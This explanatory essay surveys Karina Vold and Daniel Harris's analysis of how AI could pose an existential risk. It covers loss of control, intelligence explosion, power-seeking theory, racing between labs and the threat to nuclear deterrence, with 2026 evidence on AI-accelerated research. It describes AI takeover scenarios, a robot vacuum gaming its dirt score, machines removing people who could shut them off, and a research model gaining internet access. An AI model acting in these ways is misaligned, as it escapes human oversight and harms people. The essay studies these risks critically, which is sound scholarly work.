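# Karina Vold on How AI Could Pose an Existential Risk

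## Who is Karina Vold, and what does she count as an existential risk?

Karina Vold is a philosopher of cognitive science and artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Toronto. She studies how tools change human thinking, what machines can and cannot do, and whether AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover. Her main work on the last question is a chapter with Daniel R. Harris for the *Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*.

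In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) trace the worry about AI back to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing warned the public to expect intelligent machines to take control eventually. For decades afterwards the subject was common in films but rare in academic writing. Scholarly interest revived with deep learning, the use of artificial neural networks with many layers, which brought rapid advances in game-playing, speech and face recognition, and image generation. Vold and Harris think the films have misled people by dwelling on conscious machines that decide to destroy humanity. Their chapter examines a loss of control over a powerful system, rivalry between the groups that build such systems, and the use of AI as a weapon.

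### Career, and the date of the chapter

Vold came to AI through the philosophy of mind. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Learning from machines*, she recalls that she was studying history and political science as an undergraduate at Toronto when an interest in the mind drew her into philosophy courses. Her department lists the degree as philosophy and political science. In those courses she learned about the extended mind thesis, the view that tools outside the brain can be parts of a person's mind and not only aids to it. She took a doctorate in philosophy at McGill University and in 2017 began postdoctoral research at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. It was still unusual for a philosopher to work on AI, and she remembers in the University of Toronto's *In the mind of the machine* (April 2025) that her choice drew quizzical looks. According to the University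 of Toronto's *Karina Vold*, she also held a fellowship at the Alan Turing Institute in London during her three years in Cambridge, and she has worked with parts of the British government on regulating data and technology.

She then returned to Toronto to join the Institute for the History and Philosophy of Science and Technology. She is also a research lead at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society. Schmidt Sciences' *Karina Vold* lists her as a 2022 Early Career Fellow of AI2050, a research programme that Schmidt Sciences funds. The University of Toronto's *Appointments and Status Changes Report* (2026) shows that she was granted tenure and made an associate professor from July 1, 2026, though several outdated web pages still list her as an assistant professor.

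The chapter on existential risk was written several years before it was printed. In the Future of Life Institute's *Karina Vold*, a profile on the site of an organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, Vold gives 2019 as the year of writing. The preprint is dated 2021. The index PhilPapers lists *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics* (2023) under that year, while a library record places the printed chapter, Harris and Vold (2024), on pages 724 to 747 of a 2024 volume. The chapter's bibliography includes works published in 2020, so Harris and Vold must have kept revising after the first draft. The text still predates ChatGPT, and its remarks about what current systems can do describe the systems of about 2020.

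Vold and Harris wrote the chapter for sceptical colleagues. Vold says in her profile that in 2019 philosophers and academics in general "still needed some convincing" that AI posed an existential risk at all, and that perhaps they still do. She also meant the chapter for university teachers who wanted a text for the classroom. Both aims help to explain why it reconstructs other people's arguments and points out their weaknesses. Sceptical arguments received similar treatment later. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026), a paper in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, reconstructs three of them, on the ground that academics had given such scepticism little rigorous attention.

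### What makes a risk existential

Nearly everyone in the field agrees that a risk is existential if the bad outcome would be human extinction, but they disagree about what else qualifies. On the narrow definition, nothing else does. Vold and Harris found only one author who uses this definition, although two of the works they cite describe it as the most common. Some writers use a broader definition that includes the global collapse of civilisation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom includes any outcome that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's technological and moral potential. Others include "suffering risks", meaning outcomes with far more suffering than all that has existed on Earth so far.

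A worldwide tyranny that used AI to make itself permanent would count as an existential risk under Bostrom's definition but not under the narrow one, because humanity would survive. Vold and Harris focus mostly on extinction, because it is the least controversial case, and occasionally discuss the others. This is a high bar, and much of the harm AI might do, even on an unprecedented scale, will not meet it.

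Bostrom distinguishes existential risks from the wider class of global catastrophic risks by their scope, meaning the number of people at risk, and their severity, meaning how badly the event would affect them. An existential risk is extreme in both. It would affect all or almost all future generations, and it would cause death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. Perhaps the clearest example is an asteroid like the one that struck 66 million years ago, at the end of the age of the dinosaurs. Other global catastrophes can be as severe but affect fewer people, or affect as many people less severely. Bostrom's examples include a large pandemic, the thinning of the ozone layer and the destruction of cultural heritage.

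For most of history, only nature could pose an existential risk. Vold and Harris say this changed with the first atomic bomb in 1945. People have since created more such risks, including climate change, biodiversity loss, biological warfare and AI, and many scholars of the subject now consider this century the most dangerous humanity has faced.

Vold and Harris borrow a distinction between direct and indirect extinction risks from Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. A direct risk would itself kill everyone, such as a gamma-ray burst that struck the entire planet or enough poison spread through the atmosphere. An indirect risk would remove the conditions people need to survive. Nuclear war would more likely be an indirect risk. The explosions would be very unlikely to reach every person on Earth, but they could leave large areas uninhabitable. The loss of land could make food and other essentials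 scarce, and years of scarcity could kill the survivors. Experts give extinction through nuclear war a fairly low probability, and Vold and Harris attribute this partly to the indirect route.

The distinction between direct and indirect risks concerns how a catastrophe unfolds, not how likely it is. A longer path might lower the odds of extinction, since each step gives survivors a chance to adapt, but a slow process that nobody could reverse would be indirect and still very likely to end in extinction. Vold and Harris hold that AI could pose either kind of risk, depending on how the technology develops, and that the direct kind is less likely. They ask whether AI could play a necessary part in a catastrophe, which is a weaker condition than directly causing the deaths.

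The remaining classification, from the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, sorts risks by how they arise. Accidental risk comes from a system that behaves in ways its makers did not intend. In structural risk, the system may work as intended, but its existence changes the political or military situation, for instance by making rival states more afraid of each other. Misuse is deliberate abuse. Vold and Harris organize their chapter by these categories, treating loss of control as accidental risk, racing and the disruption of nuclear deterrence as structural risks, and weapons as misuse. They are aware that the categories overlap, since a race is a structural risk that may also make an accident more likely.

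### Why the chapter gives no probabilities

Vold and Harris decline to give a percentage chance of existential catastrophe by a certain year. An insurer can estimate the risk of house fires because houses burn down every year, but there is no record of past human extinctions from which to work out a rate. Any argument that some event could cause extinction has to be theoretical, and any estimate of when or how often this might happen is, in their view, subjective and impossible to check empirically. The standard methods of risk analysis are therefore of little use. A philosopher can still separate scenarios that are plausible enough to deserve attention, however improbable, from those that belong to science fiction. To do this, Vold and Harris examine what each argument assumes and whether its conclusion follows.

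They do not keep to this quite consistently. Later in the chapter they describe the loss of control as a very low probability risk, and they also judge likelihood when they rank direct risks below indirect ones. Their method cannot support such judgements. Laying out an argument's premises shows what would have to be true for the conclusion to hold, and a reader could accept the whole reconstruction while thinking the risk much higher than "very low", or lower still. Settling that would require evidence about actual machines, particularly about how general their abilities are.

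### Narrow and general intelligence

Vold and Harris take their definition of general intelligence from *The limits of machine intelligence* (Shevlin et al., 2019), an article Vold published in *EMBO Reports* with Henry Shevlin, Matthew Crosby and Marta Halina. The article defines general intelligence as the ability to apply one set of core mental resources to many different kinds of task. Narrow intelligence is excellence at specific tasks without that ability. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, had only narrow intelligence, as did AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Ke Jie some twenty years later. AlphaGo learned by playing millions of games against itself but could not use what it learned outside Go.

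The article also defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can solve almost all the tasks humans can. The two definitions differ slightly, because a thousand specialised programs in one box might solve a great many human tasks and still share no core resources. The authors' emphasis on learning and flexibility suggests they would have counted such a box as a collection of narrow systems.

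Machines in 2019 lacked versatility compared with many animals as well as humans. The authors pointed to social learning in bees, long-distance navigation in migratory birds, and memory and tool use in crows and their relatives. They thought even the most ingenious artificial systems fell "dramatically short" of many animals. A neural network that learned a second task often lost its ability to do the first, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. Systems were getting better at learning from a handful of examples, but each improvement was confined to a narrow setting.

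It would be hard to tell if this changed, because most benchmarks of the time, from image recognition to the video game StarCraft, measured performance on a single kind of task. Older tests of generality had also disappointed. For example, systems that did well on the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, tended to use tricks that didn't help with other tasks. Comparative psychologists have a related problem when they test animals. The mirror test for self-recognition is useless for a species with poor eyesight, and a test that requires handling a tool means something different for an octopus than for a dolphin. An animal may also understand a problem but fail the test because it cannot restrain an impulse.

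Shevlin and colleagues drew their proposals from that field. Crosby, Halina and a colleague had started a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, in which artificial agents had to obtain rewards in a simulated world with realistic physics. The agents could explore a playground beforehand but could not practice the test tasks, which included getting round obstacles, planning, and keeping track of an object that had gone out of sight. Shevlin and colleagues also suggest sorting systems by the kinds of learning they can manage. A wide range of organisms can learn by association, while bees, lizards and dogs can also learn by watching others of their species. Reasoning about causes to complete a task may be limited to humans and birds. Each system would get a profile with several dimensions instead of a single score. Many animal tests make no sense for systems without a body, so for these they would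 measure how well the systems transfer information between tasks, how long they retain it, and whether they correct their own errors.

Sceptics are often accused of moving the goalposts by saying, once a machine plays chess, that chess doesn't need intelligence. The article says almost exactly that about chess and Go. Its defence is that it states in advance what would count as intelligence, and that tests on unfamiliar tasks are hard to pass by specialising.

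### Hype, and what has changed since

In 2019, Shevlin and colleagues argued that many of AI's celebrated successes were narrow, although almost daily headlines about breakthroughs could easily suggest that machines were about to match human intelligence. They still saw no reason in principle why AGI should be impossible, allowed that bigger networks and more computing power might be all it needed, and expected the next decade to be crucial in deciding the matter.

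Vold has remained cautious about how people describe AI. In a conversation about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, she told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that part of her work was toning down the rhetoric around new systems. She thought GPT-3 had new and interesting capacities but was not AGI. In 2025 she told the University of Toronto that computer scientists were using psychological terms "too fast and loose", whereas a biologist who wants to call a raven curious must meet a very high standard. She still calls herself a techno-optimist, and she takes the warnings about AI seriously.

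Her essay on ChatGPT, written after it had passed 100 million users, is part of the same campaign. In the passages that Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* quotes, she compares those users to children on a new jungle gym, showing one another what they can do with it. She insists that the source of the ingenuity is "its users — us!"

The article and the essay are now out of date about what machines can do. By late 2026 general-purpose AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That same year, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. The models that write software also do mathematics, so the claim that AI succeeds only in narrow domains no longer holds, and neither does the claim that machines come nowhere near animals in applying what they learn from one task to another. The authors' remark about bigger networks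 and more computing power has held up much better. The comparison with crows is harder to settle, because writing a proof or a computer program doesn't test whether a machine can find its way round an obstacle to a reward.

The essay has dated in a different way. People still choose most of the purposes they use a chatbot for, but when a model finds the main idea of a proof, the ingenuity is no longer all theirs. Vold seems to recognize this, at least partly. In the same Schmidt Sciences profile, she speaks of AI outperforming people at developing scientific theories and proving theorems, and worries that humans could lose access to the knowledge.

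The change also affects the chapter on existential risk. In a footnote, Vold and Harris noted that no general AI systems existed yet and that many scholars thought they were a long way off. This was partly why they asked whether a narrow system could set off a runaway cycle of self-improvement, which would require less progress from the technology of the time. Today's models are much more advanced than that technology.

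## How does the argument from loss of control work, and where is it weak?

The oldest worry about AI and extinction is that people might build a machine too capable to stop and give it the wrong goals. Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have each written a book about this, yet Vold and Harris found that hardly anyone had set the reasoning out step by step. They did so themselves, drawing also on the philosophers David Chalmers and John Danaher, and called the result the control problem argument, or CPAX. In paraphrase it runs:

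- P1: People could build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over every other form of intelligence.
- P2: If an AI system has such an advantage over human intelligence, people may be unable to control it.
- C1: So people could build an AI system that they cannot control.
- P3: A system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals.
- C2: So people could build an AI system that they cannot control and whose goals conflict with human values.
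- P4: AI systems are likely to converge on certain intermediate goals that harm human interests.
- C3: So people could build AI systems that pose an existential threat to humanity.

P3 restates Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. P4 draws on his instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources.

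The plausibility of P1 and P2 depends on what "decisive strategic advantage" means. Bostrom means enough superiority to dominate the world. Vold and Harris say in a footnote that they mean something weaker, ability well above human level in some relevant domains. This makes P1 much easier to accept. On a generous reading of "relevant", AI's recent proofs in mathematics might already be enough. But mathematical brilliance doesn't by itself make a system hard to control, so on the weaker definition P2 needs more support. On Bostrom's definition, P2 is close to true by definition, but P1 is harder to defend.

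### The intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good published the traditional argument for P1 in 1965. Suppose a machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, including one better than itself. Its successor could do the same. If each generation uses this ability, the result is an intelligence explosion that ends in a system far beyond human ability in nearly every domain.

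Vold and Harris think the process could start with a more modest system, perhaps even a narrow one that can improve its own architecture. Their example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that got better at board games by playing against itself, though they concede that it could not have set off an explosion. The example is also weak because AlphaZero improved its play but never changed the design that people had written for it.

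To explain why a system that could improve itself would do so, Vold and Harris cite Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who both argue that a smarter agent is better placed to achieve almost any goal, so almost any agent has a reason to become smarter. This explanation relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, which the argument doesn't introduce until P4. Doubts about the thesis therefore also weaken the case for P1, at least where an intelligence explosion depends on the machine's own initiative.

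Another objection is that the process might stall. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has speculated that a "wall of complexity" limits every form of intelligence, which might partly explain why animals with bigger brains than ours aren't smarter than we are. Chalmers lists possible "defeaters". Some are motivational: further gains might not be worth the effort to a system, or its designers might not give it the goal of improving itself. Others are situational, such as a shortage of the resources needed for an upgrade. Vold and Harris agree with Chalmers that nobody has conclusively ruled out these obstacles. They conclude that an explosion is possible but not inevitable, which is enough for P1.

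There is now some evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the nonprofit evaluator METR about eleven weeks of access to internal data between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR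 found most informative.

A doubling of overall AI progress may imply a much larger speed-up in the researchers' work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, the algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so the researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra guesses that the speed-up today is nearer tenfold, close to the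 twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

This bears on the objections to P1. The machine doesn't need the motive that Vold and Harris tried to find in it, because companies are deliberately using AI to improve AI. Vold and Harris set aside deliberate engineering in a footnote as too straightforward to discuss, though they mention Eric Drexler's suggestion that human incentives could replace an internal drive. As for Bengio's wall, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis. Cotra's model does include diminishing returns. Each new discovery takes more resources than the last, so an explosion would require the help from AI to grow faster than the resources needed.

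People are still part of Good's loop, however. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and states "We are not there yet". Faster progress alone would not prove that AI had begun to take over people's role in the loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's finding is more telling because it concerns the cause of the acceleration. It makes P1 considerably more plausible than in 2021, but it doesn't establish that the gains will compound, or that a lead on well-specified tasks will become a general advantage over humanity.

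### Would people lose control?

To support P2, Vold and Harris compare humans with gorillas. The future of gorillas depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves, and Bostrom and Russell suggest that this is because humans are more intelligent. A machine with the same advantage over humans might determine our future. Vold and Harris add that advanced systems can be opaque and unpredictable. In 2016, AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol partly with strong moves that neither its engineers nor expert players had foreseen. A system that its makers can't predict might do serious damage before they can step in.

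Neither example quite shows a loss of control. AlphaGo's engineers could have switched it off mid-game, and gorillas did not design human beings, train them or decide where to put them to work. Faster research also needn't produce a machine that nobody can restrain. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low, even though they thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. P2 is only the claim that people "may" lose control, and the examples are perhaps enough to support it.

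Critics including the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun have accused people who worry about losing control of AI of imagining machines with human motives. Vold and Harris reply that the argument does not depend on machines having hatred, consciousness or a wish to kill. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone who runs a hydroelectric project and floods an anthill without any ill will toward ants. A loss of control does not require superintelligence either, since a fairly narrow system could be dangerous if it ran something critical, such as stock markets or military decisions, and its goals conflicted with ours.

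### Could a very intelligent machine have foolish goals?

Russell imagines asking a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It finds a catalyst that works extremely well but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Some critics think it is contradictory to suppose that a machine could be clever enough to find this catalyst and foolish enough to use it. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore calls this idea the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence". The writer Michael Chorost argues that a system able to imagine covering the Earth in solar panels would know that doing so was wrong. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger expects a superintelligence to be better than people at moral thinking, and therefore benevolent.

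Vold and Harris answer with the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals, and none of these skills determines which goals to pursue. They also cite David Hume's point that facts about how things are do not entail conclusions about how they ought to be, so a system might know every fact and still reach no moral conclusion.

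This reply defeats the claim that intelligence guarantees good behaviour, provided one accepts Bostrom's definition of intelligence. Metzinger seems to use a broader definition that includes moral understanding, and to that extent the two sides are discussing different things. Hume's point also has less force against a machine that learns from human writing, since it can pick up moral views without deriving them from facts. But it might not act on those views. Chorost's machine could cover the Earth in solar panels even if it knew that doing so was wrong.

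### Three obstacles to giving a machine good values

The people who build these systems could try to give them good values. How to do this is called the value alignment problem, and Vold and Harris see three obstacles to solving it.

People would have to identify the values to give an AI. Individuals are often confused about what they value, and cultures appear to differ, though Vold and Harris note research suggesting that cultures share more values than it seems. If there are many basic values and some can't be reduced to others, programmers would need the complete set, and leaving one out is among the most common mistakes. Some conflicts between values may have no right resolution.

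People would also have to state the values correctly. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and failed to exclude his food. Russell and Peter Norvig describe a robot vacuum cleaner that is scored on how much dirt it collects, so it learns to dump the dirt and clean it up again. Vold and Harris are cautious here because it isn't obvious that such tricks in simple systems predict what more intelligent ones will do.

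Thorstad (2026) develops this doubt in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In Russell's second example, a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with that sole aim, and to say whether it would give people tumours. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. The exchange is good evidence that a modern system needn't take an instruction as literally as Midas's wish was taken. It is much weaker evidence about how a system would act if its training had rewarded something slightly different from what its makers wanted, because a model may not act as it says it would.

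The remaining obstacle is that human values are themselves flawed, a point Vold had made with the philosopher Huw Price in 2018. Humans are not reliably kind to one another or to other species, so a machine that copied our standards might treat us as badly as we treat others. Even a machine that copied only the better part of today's values might fix them in place and prevent moral progress. Under Bostrom's broader definition, that could count as an existential catastrophe even though humanity would survive.

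### Why would a machine want power?

P4 is the weakest premise. Vold and Harris support it with the example of resources: nearly every goal is easier to achieve with more matter, energy and space, which humans also need. In Bostrom's story, a machine built to make paperclips takes over the resources that people need to survive. But Vold and Harris complain that the premise lacks both critical discussion and compelling examples, and say that one is inclined to dismiss many of the scenarios as science fiction. In her Future of Life Institute profile, Vold lists the strength of the instrumental convergence thesis, and the evidence for it, among her research interests.

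Philosophers have since supplied much of the missing criticism. Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Some things, such as money or power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would therefore pursue them.
- A wide range of agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

An argument for catastrophe needs the claim that AI systems would disempower humanity, but most defences establish only that power is useful. Wanting to rule the world is much rarer among people than wanting to be paid. Even when something is useful, other values can limit how someone pursues it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

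He also examines a 2021 mathematical defence by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Their agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. If it shuts down, it stays in a single state for ever, but if it keeps running it can reach many. The agent does best by staying on in most of the possible ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would therefore tend to gather resources at others' expense.

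Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, since an agent could want to keep its options open in order to save the whales. He then replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Counting states in the same way implies that most agents would enter Dreamland. If they would, the danger has an easy solution. If they would not, because they see that its states are much alike, then counting states predicts their behaviour poorly.

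Thorstad's deeper complaint is that we learn little about any real agent by shuffling its values. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. We can swap the numbers on paper, but that doesn't mean he could easily have grown up with them swapped. A machine's values will also come from its training, which won't draw them at random.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to identify what is right in the thesis. He considers an agent whose final goals are unknown and which always maximises expected utility, meaning the total value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. He treats the agent's utilities as random, so that any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as the same values shuffled among those outcomes. In his sense, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities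 over outcomes. If one option allows everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to take it. If the option widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it. Staying alive and acquiring free information roughly fit this pattern.

But most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power will predict what the random agent chooses. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and the first option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The second option lets it raise any one outcome's probability to a half, leaving each of the others at a sixth. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the others equally will choose the first option. An agent that wants only one outcome will choose the second, which gives it a chance of a half instead of a third. So we can't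 tell which option an agent would treat as more powerful without knowing something about its goals.

The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Such power would tempt almost any agent of this kind unless the drawbacks were very large or life without power was already very good. The thesis may predict rather little in a crowded world where even the strongest can't dominate. Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, or that gaining power always means taking it from others. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that each has complete power over the toppings.

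His result also makes the ambiguity in P1 more serious. Near-absolute power resembles Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, not the more modest kind that Vold and Harris define. P1 is easiest to accept in Vold and Harris's sense, but P4 is best supported in Bostrom's, and the argument has to use the same sense in both premises.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Vold and Harris test their premises against published objections but examine the steps between them less closely. They derive C2 by joining P3 to C1, but P3 concerns what is logically possible, while C1 and C2 concern what people could build. A bridge's weight and strength are logically independent, yet engineers can't combine every strength with every weight. Similarly, a superintelligent machine with terrible goals may be logically possible even if no realistic training method would produce one. The obstacles to value alignment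 support the step to C2 better than the orthogonality thesis does, because they describe how well-meaning people might build such a machine by mistake.

The step from P4 to C3 has a different gap. Goals that are "inimical to human interests" need not threaten our existence. A machine that bought up electricity and made it expensive would harm human interests without coming close to causing an existential catastrophe. P4 lacks Thorstad's claim about disempowerment. Strictly speaking, though, C3 may not depend on P4. If people could build an uncontrollable machine with any goal whatever, they could build one that aimed at human extinction. P4 is needed only to show that the danger is likely, and C3 is not a claim about likelihood.

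Vold and Harris call the risk very low and add that it depends on what motives a future system might have and on its capacity to change the world. The risk would then be low only if at least one of these conditions were improbable, and they don't estimate how probable either is.

They also hold that the argument supports only an indirect risk of extinction, because the machine doesn't directly eliminate the whole population in any of the scenarios. Russell's ocean example seems to contradict this. A chemical reaction that removed too much of the oxygen would affect people in much the same way as a poisoned atmosphere, which is one of their own examples of a direct risk. The paperclip machine better fits their description of an indirect risk, because it destroys the conditions for human life.

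Part of the difficulty may be that Vold and Harris associate directness with intent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class a powerful AI that wipes out humanity to prevent any interference with its goals as a direct risk, and Vold and Harris suppose this is because the killing is deliberate. But a gamma-ray burst is also a direct risk, even though it involves no intent.

Vold and Harris treat this scenario separately, as a case of an AI that turns malicious. They argue that an agent making such decisions would seem to need something like consciousness or "strong intentionality", and that many experts see serious obstacles to either. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their chapter. In a note on AI "motivations", they follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we can usefully describe a system as having goals if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. On that view, a chess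 program can want to protect its queen without being conscious, and a machine could remove people who might switch it off, as a step towards some other goal. Wanting people to suffer for its own sake might require more of a mind, but the scenario doesn't require that. The scenario therefore belongs with the other cases of lost control, and a lack of machine consciousness would be no reason to think it less likely.

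Vold's later remarks on consciousness, in a 2025 interview with the University of Toronto, concern a different danger. She is wary of the growing habit of describing AI systems as agents, and warns that if the public gets used to thinking of them as conscious, we might be quick to give them rights and protections that we deny to other species. She doesn't say whether AI is or could be conscious.

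## How could AI lead to catastrophe through rivalry and war?

Rivalry between states and companies already exists, unlike a machine that escapes human control. Vold and Harris regard the dangers of rivalry and war as more immediate and practical than those in the control problem argument. They give rivalry and war less space only because other technologies, especially nuclear weapons, have raised similar problems before.

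### Racing and the cost of a pause

The chapter's account of racing comes mainly from Bostrom. Some safety measures may depend so closely on a system's components that nobody can design or install them until the system is nearly finished. Its developers would then have to pause to do the safety work. If the work takes a long time and a competitor is close behind, the competitor can skip it and take the lead. Unless the teams agree on safety standards, each has a reason to do as little safety work as possible. Bostrom calls this a "risk-race to the bottom".

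Other safety measures make the finished system less effective, for example by slowing it down or limiting what it can do. A team in a close race for a large prize will be reluctant to accept this, but a team with a long lead could accept it, or pause, and still come first.

Vold and Harris don't think skimping on safety could cause extinction directly, but it could do so indirectly if a hurried team left out the precautions that would have prevented an intelligence explosion. This danger of racing is therefore no greater than the danger of losing control of AI. Hasty work could also leave weaknesses for malicious people to exploit, even without an intelligence explosion.

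Events in 2026 partly tested the claim about pausing. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company stopped again from September 20 to October 1, this time halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI also accepted something like Bostrom's handicap, because the extra monitoring would use computing power, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

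Two pauses of about two weeks show that a company in a close race can pause, but they hardly refute Bostrom's claim about incentives. He was worried about safety work that takes so long that a team could lose its lead. The September pause also followed an incident that OpenAI could see, and a company would have no such prompt to pause if a flaw were hidden.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, fits the argument better. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, criticised that decision in November, when it organised a statement against the company. The Next Web reports that, days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, but a company that was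 merely afraid of falling behind would have said much the same, so the statement is poor evidence either way.

OpenAI's leaders have since looked for a way to slow down together with rivals. Siddiqui (2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*) reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, and that agreement might be difficult. In November the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On November 30 Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would need safeguards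 in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

An agreement of this kind is the obvious answer to Bostrom's problem, because no company falls behind if they all stop. Proposing one also means accepting that a company that stopped alone would be at a disadvantage. Each company would have to trust the others' measurements, and any that didn't join would benefit from the others' restraint. Governments might be even harder to persuade. Altman and Brockman themselves observe that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

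### When talk of a race leads to conflict

Talk of an AI race may be dangerous even if there is no race. Vold and Harris draw on Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argue that the military language of racing encourages competitors to see each other as threats or enemies. A government that expects a rival to gain technological dominance has a motive to attack before that happens. The resulting war might not involve AI systems. Vold and Harris leave open whether such a war could threaten human survival, and say that AI's contribution would at best be indirect.

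A long lead may not make developers safer, because a lead long enough to allow a careful pause may also frighten a rival government. The leader would have to convince its rivals that it was using the time for safety work, and they would have little reason to believe it.

Companies increasingly describe AI development as a race. In *Computer says, “war”* (2026), Toni Erskine and Steven Miller, who study international politics, describe how American technology firms dropped or worked around their own restrictions on military work while appealing to a contest with China. The head of Palantir, a data analytics company that works for the military, called the development of AI "our Oppenheimer moment". OpenAI told the US government that the race was effectively over if American firms could not train on copyrighted material while Chinese firms could. Erskine and Miller point out that such appeals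 serve commercial interests. Their examples establish that companies use the language of racing to win contracts and favourable rules, but it is much harder to tell whether this language has brought any government closer to war.

### Finding the submarines

Vold and Harris report a more specific worry, that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. A state that can retaliate after a nuclear attack gives its enemies a strong reason not to launch one. Submarines armed with nuclear missiles help preserve that ability because an enemy can't be sure of finding them. AI could make them easier to find by combining better surveillance, unmanned underwater vehicles and rapid data analysis. A state that could track and destroy its rival's submarines might in theory strike first and escape retaliation. The rival would know this, and even a government with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to escalate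 early in a crisis, before it lost the ability to respond.

Suppose, for illustration, that a country has four submarines at sea and that finding one doesn't change an enemy's chance of finding the others. If the chance of finding each is 10%, the chance of finding all four is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, so the chance that at least one stays hidden is 99.99%. If AI raises the chance of finding each to 90%, the chance of finding all four rises to about 66%, and the chance that at least one stays hidden falls to about 34%.

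Even at the higher figure, an attacker would still face about a one-in-three chance of retaliation, so a first strike wouldn't be sensible, though the submarines' owner might well be nervous. The assumption of independence also understates the defender's risk, because a breakthrough in sensing would probably help to expose all the submarines at once. In the extreme case, where the enemy finds either every submarine or none, a 10% chance of finding each is also a 10% chance of finding all four, a thousand times higher than if the chances were independent.

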